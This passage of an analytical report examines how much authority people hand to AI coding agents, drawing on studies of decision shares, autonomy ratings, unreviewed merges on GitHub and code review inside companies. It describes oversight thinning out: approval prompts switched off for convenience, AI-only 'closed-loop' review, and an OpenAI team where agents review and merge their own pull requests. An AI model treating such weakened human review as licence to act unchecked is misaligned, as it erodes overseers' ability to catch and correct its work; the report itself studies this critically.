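On this measure, the agent did about 72% of the deciding. But the calculation treats all the plans as equally plausible and equally different from one another. The developer decided almost nothing if the three plans differ only in how they name files, but may have made the most important decision in the job if only one of them sends customers' addresses to an outside company. The calculation also leaves out the developer's power to reject all three.

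When Claude Code stopped on its own, it was most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of such stops), according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a summary of the February study.

*Atria Dawn* (2026), a report by the developers of an AI model of the same name, records who proposed an option separately from who chose it. It uses 769 task records from 56 people who worked on the model. In decisions about methods and parameters, AI made 64.6% of the proposals, while humans made the final choice 85.5% of the time and AI 9.2%. AI's share of these decisions therefore depends on whether they are credited to whoever proposed the option or whoever chose it. The records are self-reported, and people may prefer to remember themselves as the ones who chose.

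Even the proposals can be joint work. One developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) drafted a plan and then had an agent check it for omissions. Others had the agent interview them about missing details, so the agent chose the questions they answered. Anthropic's method has no category for shared decisions. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), a study of conversations with a humanlike chatbot, uses a "hybrid" category, but two researchers had to code the transcripts line by line, which would be impractical for 400,000 private sessions.

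A company could at least test whether people use judgement when they choose between an agent's plans. It could shuffle the order of the plans, or vary which one the agent recommends, and see whether people's choices follow the order or the recommendation. A developer who takes the first plan whatever it contains contributes about as much judgement as Omar did by refusing requests at random.

### Whether agents' share is growing

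The trend in decision shares matters more than their level for judging whether people are handing over authority faster than the evidence justifies. A classifier that always lists too many of the user's decisions gets the level wrong, but it can still detect a change if its errors stay the same. Anthropic's main report gives the decision shares only as averages over all seven months.

A monthly series would also have to account for changes in the mix of work. Between October and April, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis together grew from about 10% to 20%. If people plan documents more closely than bug fixes, people's average share of planning would rise even if nobody changed their habits.

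In *Atria Dawn*, the median number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5 among 22 participants over four weeks in August and September 2026. The report warns against reading this as growing autonomy, because humans still made most of the final choices and each choice simply led to more actions. That may be right, but the report gives decision shares for the project as a whole, so they can't show that the human share held steady while the number of actions rose.

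The same report concedes that nobody can closely check all the agent work that now goes into a single decision. Many of the researchers had also switched off approval prompts so that long runs wouldn't stall. "Convenience, rather than any deliberate allocation of authority" set the boundary in practice, according to *Atria Dawn*. This is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will be given authority only after there is evidence that it is reliable. However, much of the delegated work was running and reporting on experiments, where mistakes are often easy to fix.

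### Anthropic's autonomy rating

In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) had Claude rate how far users delegated decision-making in about a million Claude.ai conversations from November 2025. The average rating was 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The rating distinguishes autonomy from automation, in which Claude completes a task with little input from the user. A request to translate a paragraph into French is highly automated but leaves Claude little to decide. Requests through the API received lower autonomy ratings than chats, even though about three quarters of the API requests counted as automation.

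The scale is coarse. Software development and personal life management both averaged about 3.5, although decisions in the two can have very different consequences. Appel and colleagues tested the ratings mainly for "directional accuracy", which means a higher score should usually indicate more autonomy, but the exact numbers are unreliable.

The main text of the index's June edition (Anthropic, 2026) doesn't show whether the average has risen since, because it compares products and types of output and gives no overall average to compare with the 3.4. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher than conversations in the chat and Cowork products. About two thirds of that gap arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when producing the same kind of output. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while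 the median Claude Code session that did so had one human prompt.

Claude Code users more often work with the most capable models, but this doesn't fully explain the gap. Among sessions on Sonnet models alone, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. People may therefore hand over more decisions when they move from a chat window to an agent, even if the model is similar.

The index does track a related measure over time, the share of "directive" conversations, in which the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with minimal discussion. On Claude.ai this share rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Appel and colleagues suggest that new features, such as persistent memory, may have encouraged more collaboration. They had also switched to a newer model to classify conversations, though they say such changes usually have modest effects.

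### Gartner's 15% forecast

The research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) predicts that agents will make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028, up from 0% in 2024. It does not say what counts as one decision.

Suppose the staff of the online shop make 100 decisions a day, and the shop adds an agent that sorts 18 emails a day into folders. If each email counts as a decision, the agent makes 18 of 118 decisions, or just over 15%, and the forecast has come true for this shop, even though the staff still make all the decisions they made before. If sorting an email is too trivial to count, the agent's share is zero.

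The starting figure of 0% can be right only if agentic AI excludes the software that was approving card payments without human involvement long before 2024. Under that definition, a company could raise its percentage by replacing an old automatic system with an agent, without taking any decisions away from people. It is also unclear whether an agent decides "autonomously" if an employee reviews its decisions the next day.

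The same press release predicts that companies will cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. Both forecasts could come true, because the surviving projects might handle very large numbers of small decisions.

Gartner (2026) used a clearer unit when it later forecast that at least 80% of governments will deploy agents to automate routine decision-making by 2028. But a government that lets an agent renew parking permits would count the same as one that lets agents decide benefit claims. A forecast of the share of refunds over $100 that shops pay without an employee deciding to would cover far less, but someone could check it in 2028.

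## Code merged without human review in public repositories

Public software projects record who proposed each accepted change, who commented on it and who accepted it. Researchers can therefore count these decisions without having to define what a decision is. Their best-known result is that people accept about 80% of some AI-assisted changes without any recorded review. Judging whether that is unusual requires knowing how often people skip review of human-written code.

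### Pull requests, reviews and merges

A repository holds a project's files and the history of changes to them. Developers save their changes in units called commits. They open a pull request to propose adding one or more commits to the project's main version, and accepting those commits is called merging. On GitHub, anyone can usually open a pull request on a public project, but only people with write access can merge it.

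In review, which takes place between proposing a change and merging it, other people read the change, comment on it, and ask for revisions or approve it. Automated tests often run as well. Some projects require a second person's approval, while others let developers with write access merge their own requests immediately.

Suppose the online shop publishes its invoice code and the agent opens a pull request with the sales tax change. A colleague who reads the pull request is reviewing the edits after the agent has made them but before they reach the main version. If nobody reads it before the merge, the agent has in effect decided what goes into the shop's code. The shop can revert the merge, but other companies that have installed the new version keep any flaws until they update.

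### How researchers detect AI authorship

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace left by coding agents. Some agents commit from their own bot account. Others add text to the commit message, such as a "Co-authored-by" line that names Claude. The agent Aider adds "(aider)" to the developer's name. Some leave almost nothing except a configuration file with instructions for the agent, such as CLAUDE.md.

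Searching for only one of these traces misses most of the activity. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 Claude Code commits by combining methods, while looking up bot accounts found only 28,154, or 3.3% as many. Pull requests and commits also reveal different agents. Codex had the most pull requests of any agent but barely appeared in commits, and a census of pull requests missed 79% of the projects whose commits showed Claude Code.

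The combined count is still a minimum. According to Amplifying's *Methodology*, 13 of the 35 agents it tracks work under the developer's identity and leave no public signal it can detect. Teams can turn off attribution, and a "squash merge", which combines a pull request's commits into one, can remove the agent's name. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) describes crediting AI as strategic communication, so developers who disclose their use of agents may differ from those who don't.

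Researchers count any agent work they fail to detect as human. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) studied 349,156 pull requests for code that sets up servers, networks and access rights in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* Among the requests that didn't declare an agent, about a third came from conventional bots, which mostly update the outside software a project uses. Of the rest, 12.3% had traces of an AI agent in their commits. A study that checked only who opened each request would have counted all of these as human work.

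### The share of public code that agents write

Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), with data to December 1, found an agent's mark on 17.8% of the 1,990 most recent public pull requests on GitHub, down from 21% in both the August and November editions. The December edition also reports 30.1% for October across projects in 32 programming languages. The gap between 17.8% and 30.1% is far larger than the sampling error of about two percentage points. The two figures come from different sets of projects and different methods, so the marked share is probably best given as between 18% and 30%.

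AI Focus' *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026) reports that Claude Code's share of public commits rose from about 0.7% in late September 2025 to 4.5% in mid-March 2026, when all AI coding tools together accounted for about 5%. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 repositories for the software packages that other software depends on most. The share of commits there that declared AI involvement rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026.

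Counting projects gives the highest figures because a project counts if it contains a single trace of a coding agent. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found traces in 72% of projects created after August 2025 and 26% of older ones. The new projects all had at least ten stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, so the sample leaves out most abandoned experiments.

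### Hard cases of unreviewed merging

A change is merged without human review if no human examined it before the merge. Researchers can't observe who read a change, so they usually check whether anyone other than the account that opened the request left a comment or review. This check can misclassify both reviewed and unreviewed changes.

The person who prompted the agent often merges its work too. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) compared 33,596 agent pull requests with 6,618 human ones. Among merged requests, the account that opened the request also merged it in 77.5% of agent cases and 57.6% of human ones. Some of these had a review, since a colleague may approve a change and leave its author to merge it. Without a colleague's review, a developer who wrote the change by hand still knows at least roughly what is in it. A developer who prompted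 an agent may have checked every line, which is a real review of someone else's work, or may have read none of it, and the public record doesn't show which.

Whether merged code counts as reviewed can also depend on which account the agent uses. GitHub's Copilot agent opens pull requests from its own account, so the developer who prompted it can count as a separate reviewer. If Claude Code's work is submitted under the developer's account, that developer's reading of the code doesn't count as a review, however careful it was.

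Sometimes the only reviewer is another AI system. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined the same 33,596 agent pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset that many of these studies use. They found no recorded review for 61.4%, reviews only by AI for 22.7%, and some human participation for 15.9%. Counting only human review raises the unreviewed share from 61% to 84%. These figures include requests that nobody merged. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, call AI review of an agent's code "closed-loop" review, but warn that a human may also have reviewed the same request.

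A project's maintainer can also read a change and merge it without writing anything, and Duma and colleagues count such requests as unreviewed. They also can't separate a detailed critique from a comment that just says "thanks", so their measure of human participation includes some remarks that aren't reviews. More than a quarter of the human comments on agent requests were commands to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check. Even when an approval is recorded, the person may have clicked the button without reviewing the change, as with the permission prompts discussed earlier.

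A project with one maintainer has no second person to review code. Its unreviewed merges are weak evidence of trust in agents, because the maintainer's own code went unreviewed too. Researchers try to exclude such projects by requiring a minimum number of stars, but a popular project can still have a single maintainer.

### The 80% finding

In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) compared AI-assisted pull requests from popular projects in the AIDev dataset with 174,567 pull requests labelled as human from the same projects and period. They counted the merged pull requests that no human other than the creator had reviewed or commented on. They also grouped contributors by how much of a project's code they had written before its first AI-assisted pull request.

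| Who opened the request | Merged | No feedback from another human | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot account | 4,751 | 83 | 1.7% |
| Human with AI, top half of code owners | 4,953 | 3,004 | 60.7% |
| Human with AI, lower half of code owners | 692 | 398 | 57.5% |
| Human with AI, no prior code | 13,618 | 11,817 | 86.8% |
| Human only, top half of code owners | 54,261 | 7,971 | 14.7% |
| Human only, lower half of code owners | 5,385 | 1,239 | 23.0% |
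| Human only, no prior code | 80,396 | 18,497 | 23.0% |

Gao and colleagues write that about 80% of merged AI-assisted pull requests from people without prior code were unreviewed, but their data show 87% for that group. The share was 79% for all pull requests that a human opened with AI help, and the comparable figure for human-only pull requests was 19.8%. AI-assisted pull requests from people without prior code took about four hours to merge on average, compared with nearly four days for human-only pull requests from such people.

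The 1.7% for bot accounts is low partly because the study treats whichever account opened the request as its creator. A comment from the person who assigned the task therefore counts as outside feedback if a bot opened the request, but not if that person opened it. Across both kinds of request, 15,302 of 24,014 (64%) were unreviewed.

Most of these people weren't strangers to the projects, so the 87% doesn't show that projects let strangers add AI-written code unchecked. About 24,000 of the agent requests in AIDev were merged, and Yoshioka and colleagues found that someone other than the submitter merged 22.5% of those, or about 5,400. Even if all 5,400 came from people without prior code, the submitters themselves merged the other 8,200 of that group's 13,618 requests, or 60%, which required write access. Some may have joined the project after its first AI-assisted request, or used a second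 username that Gao and colleagues did not match to the first.

The mix of agents in AIDev also differs from today's. Codex opened 65% of the agent pull requests in AIDev, and Claude Code opened 1.4%. In Amplifying's December 2026 sample, Claude Code accounted for about 95% of the requests with an agent's mark. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that the median time for maintainers to decide was within an hour for Codex requests and 13 hours for Copilot requests. Because AIDev results depend so heavily on Codex in 2025, they may not apply to Claude Code in 2026.

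### Why another study kept 89% as human-reviewed

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) started with 11,048 closed agent pull requests and kept 9,799 as "human-reviewed". That looks like an 89% review rate, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 79% unreviewed.

The 89% comes from a filter that the researchers applied before their analysis. They removed 1,249 requests on which only bots had commented, because they wanted to study how people decide. They describe the filter as removing every request without a human comment, but the remaining set includes requests that maintainers closed without commenting, so it seems to have kept requests with no comments at all. The filter may also have counted comments from the person who opened the request as human, whereas Gao and colleagues exclude them. The study also covered only projects with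 at least 500 stars, where a second person is more likely to be available.

Peralta and colleagues got results much closer to those of *On Autopilot?* when they read 364 of the merged requests. In 79.1% of them, they saw neither a round of feedback and revision nor a correction by a reviewer. Some of these may still have been reviewed, because a reviewer can read a change and find nothing to fix. The results also varied greatly by agent, with reviewers visibly shaping 29 of 49 merged requests from Copilot but only 1 of 167 from Codex.

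### How often people merge human code unreviewed

The figures in *On Autopilot?* show that people merge AI-assisted code without outside feedback four times as often as human-written code, but Duma and colleagues found almost no difference. In projects where they had both agent and human pull requests, 69.9% of agent requests and 69.2% of human ones showed no human participation in review. Human requests were slightly more likely to have no recorded review of any kind (34.5% compared with 28.9%).

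The two studies' figures differ even for human code, at 20% in one and 69% in the other. Duma and colleagues count only review comments, while Gao and colleagues also count general discussion and formal reviews. This probably explains much of the gap, but not why agent and human code look so different in one study and so similar in the other.

The mix of projects could explain that. Suppose a team project merges 10% of its pull requests unreviewed and a solo project merges 90% unreviewed, regardless of whether a human or an agent wrote them. The team project has 100 human requests and 10 agent requests, while the solo project has 10 human requests and 100 agent requests. Together, the two projects merge 19 of 110 human requests (17%) and 91 of 110 agent requests (83%) unreviewed. This resembles the result in *On Autopilot?*, even though each project reviews human and agent requests at the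 same rate.

Gao and colleagues took both groups from the same projects but added up requests across all of them, so the mix of projects could still affect their comparison. Figures from Duma and colleagues suggest that this mix matters a great deal. In the projects where they could compare agents with humans, 29% of agent requests had no recorded review. In the other projects in their sample, the share works out to 74%. Barrak and colleagues studied acceptance instead of review and found a reversal. Overall, people merged 87.4% of requests with undeclared agent traces and 78.9% of human ones, but within the same project, they merged the agent requests 4.0 percentage points less often.

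Undeclared agents would bias the comparison in the other direction. If 12.3% of the "human" requests in *On Autopilot?* were agent-assisted, and people merged 79% of those without review, the rate for requests made without agents would be about 11.5% instead of 19.8%. The 12.3% comes from infrastructure code over a longer period, so this estimate of the error is only rough.

To settle the question, researchers would need to compare similar changes by the same people in the same project. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) came close in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, but they measured revision instead of review. They matched 567 Claude Code pull requests from early 2025 with pull requests the same people had made without it in the same projects. Projects merged 83.8% of the agent pull requests and 91.0% of the human ones. Of the merged pull requests, 54.9% of the agent ones and 58.5% of the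 human ones were merged unchanged. Developers revised agent code about as often as their own, and projects rejected it more often. This is some evidence against the idea that people stop checking code once an agent writes it, at least among Claude Code's earliest users.

The baseline shows that human code was also commonly merged without review. Agent code probably goes unreviewed more often overall, but it is not yet clear whether a given team reviews an agent's code less than a colleague's.

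### Whether review declined in 2026

Amplifying tracks how often pull requests from AI agents are merged without human review. It counts a pull request as reviewed if GitHub lists a human other than its author as a reviewer. The headline figure covers projects that belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars. Amplifying's *Autonomy* (2026) found no human reviewer for 44.3% of 230 merged agent pull requests between May 7 and June 5. Amplifying found none for 54.5% of 268 between July 16 and August 14.

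The difference is about 10 percentage points. For two simple random samples, its standard error is

√(0.443 × 0.557 / 230 + 0.545 × 0.455 / 268) ≈ 0.045

The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 19 percentage points. If the true rate hadn't changed, a gap as large as the one observed would appear by chance in about one comparison in 40. A third sample, from July 30 to August 28, gave 56%, but it adds little independent evidence because it overlaps the second by about two weeks.

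However, the samples aren't simple random samples. Amplifying takes up to 120 requests from each agent, and the set of agents changed between the two periods. ZCode, which had a human reviewer for only 13.3% of its requests, was added in the second period. Jules had a human reviewer for 37.5% of its requests in the first period, but Amplifying withheld its rate for the second because the sample was too concentrated in a few projects.

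| Agent | Reviewed by a human, May–June | Reviewed by a human, July–August |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 87.5% | 70.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 78.3% | 79.5% |
| Devin | 41.7% | 32.0% |
| OpenAI Codex | 38.7% | 32.0% |
| Claude Code | 33.3% | 44.4% |
| Average of these five | 55.9% | 51.7% |

Among the five agents with current rates in both periods, the average unreviewed share rose about 4 points, from 44.1% to 48.3%. This is less than half of the headline change and well within sampling error.

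Weighting agents by output might reverse the trend, because Claude Code opens far more public pull requests than the other agents and its unreviewed share fell from 66.7% to 55.6%. Each agent's rate is based on only a few dozen pull requests, so this fall may also be due to chance.

The set of projects also changed. If agents spread to small organisations with one developer, the unreviewed share would rise even if every existing team reviewed as much of its code as before. To show a decline in review, Amplifying would have to follow the same projects over time, or at least report results by project size and number of active maintainers.

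The account that opens a pull request also affects the tracker's results. Copilot uses its own account, so its high rate may partly reflect developers reviewing work they requested themselves. Devin also uses its own account but has a low rate, so this can't explain all the differences between agents.

### Where review is missing

Merging code without review gives an agent little power over anyone else in a new hobby project, but much more in a package that thousands of companies install. Narayanan and Kapoor's account predicts that agents will gain freedom in hobby projects before they gain it in widely used packages.

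Some of the data fit the idea that people review code more closely when the risk is higher. Agent traces are nearly three times as common in new projects as in older ones. In Amplifying's July and August data, the human review rate for Claude Code's work was 31.7% across all projects and 44.4% in those with an organisation or at least ten stars. For Cursor's work, the rates were 40% and 70.7%. But larger projects also have more people available to review, so the pattern doesn't show that anyone matched the level of review to the risk.

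By July 2026, the declared AI share of commits to critical packages was close to the share that AI Focus had reported for all public commits in March. The two counts use different detection methods and cover different months, so they can't be compared closely, but they don't suggest that agents are largely absent from software that many others depend on. Neither count measures whether people reviewed the commits.

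Few projects had written rules for AI agents when the agents arrived. Gao and colleagues searched project documents for the names of agents and related words, then read a sample from 145 projects. Only 19 of those had guidance on using AI agents, and the share among all projects is probably lower because the search selected documents that mentioned the subject. Most of the guidance asked contributors to disclose their use of AI. Projects without a special policy may still apply their ordinary review rules to agents, so the lack of one is only weak evidence of carelessness.

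### Later defects and reverts

Skipping review could be a reasonable use of people's time if unreviewed agent code rarely caused problems, but most of the evidence so far covers the code only when it is merged, not afterwards.

Barrak and colleagues compared 2,645 agent requests with human ones from the same projects. They looked for six patterns that can waste computing resources or make infrastructure harder to manage, such as oversized servers. Agents introduced at least one of these patterns in 10.4% of their requests, and humans did so in 10.3% of theirs. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.83 to 1.25, so a moderate difference in either direction is possible. The patterns aren't bugs or security flaws, and the comparison doesn't separate reviewed requests from unreviewed ones.

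Watanabe and colleagues found that people revised 45.1% of merged agent requests, and that 47.7% of the revisions the study examined included bug fixes. So people fixed bugs in roughly one in five merged requests after the agent's first submission. Those bugs would have been merged if people had accepted the code immediately. The share with bugs may be different for unreviewed merges, since developers may choose to skip review for simple changes.

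Automated tests don't fully replace human review. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three well-known projects judged patches that had passed a benchmark's tests, without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. They would have refused many of the AI's patches, though some refusals may concern style or project conventions instead of errors. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

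Reverts, in which a project undoes an earlier merge, are an unreliable measure of failure. Nachuma and Zibran decided against using them as a main outcome because projects also undo changes when they redesign or reorganise code. A revert rate would also miss errors. If an agent's code rounds a shop's sales tax wrongly, a developer will probably correct the line in a new commit and leave the original merge in place. An error that nobody notices leaves no trace in the record, and errors are more likely to go unnoticed when nobody read the change before it was merged.

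Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study in which projects merged 81.2% of agent requests with a single reviewer and 80.3% of those with several people involved. The study doesn't cover later fixes or reverts, so the similar rates can't show whether involving more people made the code safer. A better test would randomly assign some of a project's similar agent changes to human review and count the faults that users and developers found in each group over the following months.

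## Code review inside companies that use agents heavily

Companies have better records of code review than the public can see on GitHub, but they rarely publish them. Anthropic and Google have published how much of their code AI writes, but those figures don't show who decided to accept the code.

### Who wrote the code and who accepted it

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged to production were attributable to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have also estimated 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

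AI writes 75% of new code at Google, up from 25% in October 2024 and 50% in fall 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Google's "new code" may not mean the same as Anthropic's merged lines, so the gap between Google's 75% and Anthropic's 80% is weak evidence of which company relies more on AI.

Suppose agents write 80% of one company's code and an employee carefully reads every change. At another company, agents write 20% of the code, and the company merges half of that unread. The second company has let agents decide what goes into 10% of its new code, while the first has let them decide none. To measure this kind of authority, an outsider needs to know AI's share of the code and the share of AI's code that nobody reviewed.

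Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that engineers approve the AI-generated code (Kanchwala, 2026, *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*). Taken literally, this means none of it enters the codebase without a person's approval. But the statement doesn't show how carefully engineers read the code before they approve it.

Anthropic says its engineers direct Claude and review the code it writes instead of typing code themselves. A Claude reviewer also checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged. Anthropic doesn't say whether a person must also approve each change, or what share of changes a person reads.

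Anthropic tested its AI reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The reviewer can therefore find errors that good engineers missed, though most of those bugs would still have reached users. The company doesn't report how many good changes the reviewer would have flagged. This matters here as it did with Ruth, who caught every bad action but also refused some good ones.

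### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company that shared its internal records on condition of anonymity. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting how much anyone used them. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

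In early 2025, the company's average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 that had risen to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many, and the company labelled about 90% of requests as written by AI. The median request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. To estimate its effect, He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, and used coworkers' output in the same months to account for company-wide changes. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the size of the effect is uncertain. He and colleagues also regard the company as a nearly ideal place for AI to raise output, so the effect is probably smaller at other companies.

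### Who reviewed the extra code

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Many requests had both.

The share of requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%. In the other human reviews, people approved the change without commenting, which the researchers call silent approval. The table applies these shares to a company that starts with 100 requests a month and ends with 310.

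| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent human approval | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People reviewed more than twice as many requests as before, but the number that no human reviewed rose ninefold. There were 1.5 times as many reviewers, and on average each commented on about as many requests as before and silently approved about twice as many. The study's median reviewer likewise commented on about three requests a month throughout. As on GitHub, some silent approvals may follow a careful reading.

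Research on public repositories left it unclear whether a team reviews an agent's code less than a colleague's. At this company it apparently didn't. When He and colleagues compared requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review and received about 9% more human comments. Reviewers therefore seem to have run short of time for everyone's code, and not to have singled out AI's code for less attention. (The researchers couldn't see how the company applied its label, and it may have labelled some kinds of change more often than others.)

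*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that the review rate for non-AI requests at 224 organisations with AI projects stayed at about 80%, so a shortage of reviewers isn't inevitable, at least in public code.

After the mandate, AI-written requests took about 20% longer than others from the first human review until someone merged or closed them. This is calendar time, so it includes hours when nobody was reading the request. The number of review rounds didn't rise, which suggests the delay didn't come from extra rework.

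At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of the company's merged requests took at least 66 hours from the first commit, and this figure was lower in early 2026. For requests with a human comment, it peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The company had mostly recovered its speed by sending fewer requests through careful human review. Late in the study, it also began letting some changes through with AI review and automatic approval.

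### What flat merge and revert rates can show

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of unmerged requests rose from 9% to 15%. Like the approval rate for permission prompts, the merge rate is a poor measure of quality because lenient reviewers raise it.

The share of requests that reverted an earlier change declined slightly. If reviewers had started approving many changes that visibly broke things, developers would probably have reverted more of them, so the decline is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But the number of failures can grow even if the share stays flat. If 1% of requests are reverts and the total rises from 1,000 to 3,100, the number of reverts rises from 10 to 31, and users may experience three times as many faults.

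As in public repositories, reverts miss errors that nobody notices or that developers fix with new code, and they can't show whether the code will be hard to maintain. Bug-fix requests per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, while total requests rose to 1.8 times. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code.

They did check what developers did after merging a change. Developers were more likely to open a bug fix within a week of merging AI-written code than after merging other code, but they were also more likely, by almost the same amount, to open a request for a new feature. This suggests that they were busier overall and weren't mainly repairing AI's mistakes. The check counts only fixes by the developer who made the original change, so it misses faults that a colleague had to repair. It also compares AI-written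 code with other code rather than reviewed code with unreviewed code, so it couldn't show that skipping human review was safe even if it counted every fix.

### The arithmetic of reviewing capacity

Review can't keep up with code unless people spend more time on it or need less time per change. For any period,

share of requests reviewed × minutes per reviewed request = total reviewing minutes / number of requests

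Suppose ten people each spend five hours a week on review, or 3,000 minutes together. With 100 requests a week, they can spend 30 minutes on each. If requests double but reviewing hours don't, they can spend 15 minutes on each request, or leave some unreviewed and spend 20 minutes on each of three quarters of them or 30 minutes on each of half.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times its earlier level, while the number of requests grew to 3.1 times. If each reviewer spent as much time on review as before, the time available per request fell by about half. But the company also reviewed a smaller share of requests, so someone who used to spend 30 minutes on each review would have had about 19 minutes, and the changes were typically longer. The study didn't measure reading time, so reviewers may have worked longer hours or read faster with AI's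 help.

Reviewers may be under more pressure at Anthropic, where the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If an engineer used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code, reading eight times as much at the same pace would take eight hours. Engineers who no longer type code have more time for review, but one who spent four hours a day on it would still have only half as much time per line as before.

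Anthropic says human code review has become "a new bottleneck". It explains this with Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that when one part of a process speeds up, the parts that haven't sped up limit the overall pace. This is some evidence that people still check much of Anthropic's code before it merges, because review wouldn't delay changes that could skip it. However, Anthropic doesn't report how long changes wait or how many get a human review. If the bottleneck disappears, outsiders won't be able to tell from the company's speed whether people have become faster at reviewing code or have stopped doing it.

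### OpenAI's team with optional human review

One team at OpenAI no longer requires human code review. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how three engineers, later seven, built a software product in which Codex wrote every line, including the tests. In five months they merged about 1,500 pull requests, and the codebase grew to around a million lines.

People on the team can review a pull request but don't have to. Codex reviews its own changes, asks other agents to review them, and revises the code until those agents approve it. Agents often merge their own pull requests, and few checks can block a merge.

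The team could have read every line, but this would have taken each engineer more than three hours a day, assuming five seconds a line. A million lines over 1,500 requests is about 670 lines per request, and the team averaged 3.5 requests per engineer per day.

The team also uses automated checks to enforce rules that the engineers set, such as which parts of the program may depend on which others. Agents are supposed to turn to a person when a decision needs human judgement. Engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code. Agents now look for such code regularly and propose fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

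Lopopolo argues that when agents produce code much faster than people can attend to it, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He concedes that the policy would be irresponsible in a team that produced code slowly. But the harm from a mistake depends more on what the code does than on how fast the team can correct it. Leaking customers' addresses does more harm than breaking a button in an internal tool, even if an agent repairs the leak within a minute.

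The product was a beta version with hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some outside testers, so most mistakes probably had minor consequences. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that people will give agents more freedom first where less is at stake. But Lopopolo reports neither how many requests people reviewed nor how many faults reached users, so his account is weak evidence that the arrangement is reliable enough to copy. He also warns against assuming it would work elsewhere without similar investment, and says the team doesn't know how well the code's design will hold up over years.

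### Amazon's disputed rule on sign-off

In March 2026, Amazon discussed several outages of its shopping site at a meeting of its retail technology teams. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, relayed a Financial Times report that, after the outages, senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon told her that it had no such requirement.

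In its own statement, Amazon also says that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blames its systems for letting the engineer's error have such a wide effect. The case shows how limited the AI-written share of code can be as a measure, because it would count the change as entirely human even though the idea came from an AI tool.

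Other reports suggest that Amazon added some checks. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites internal documents, first reported by CNBC, in which senior vice president Dave Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, says the measures were temporary and covered about 335 systems that can directly affect customers.

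These accounts may be compatible, because a temporary rule for every change to critical systems is different from a special approval requirement for engineers who use AI. There is better evidence for the temporary rule than for the approval requirement, which Amazon denies. Amazon does say that it introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems, the ones that customers rely on, after an earlier interruption at its cloud business, AWS. It presents this as a general lesson about access controls and says that such incidents can happen with any developer tool.

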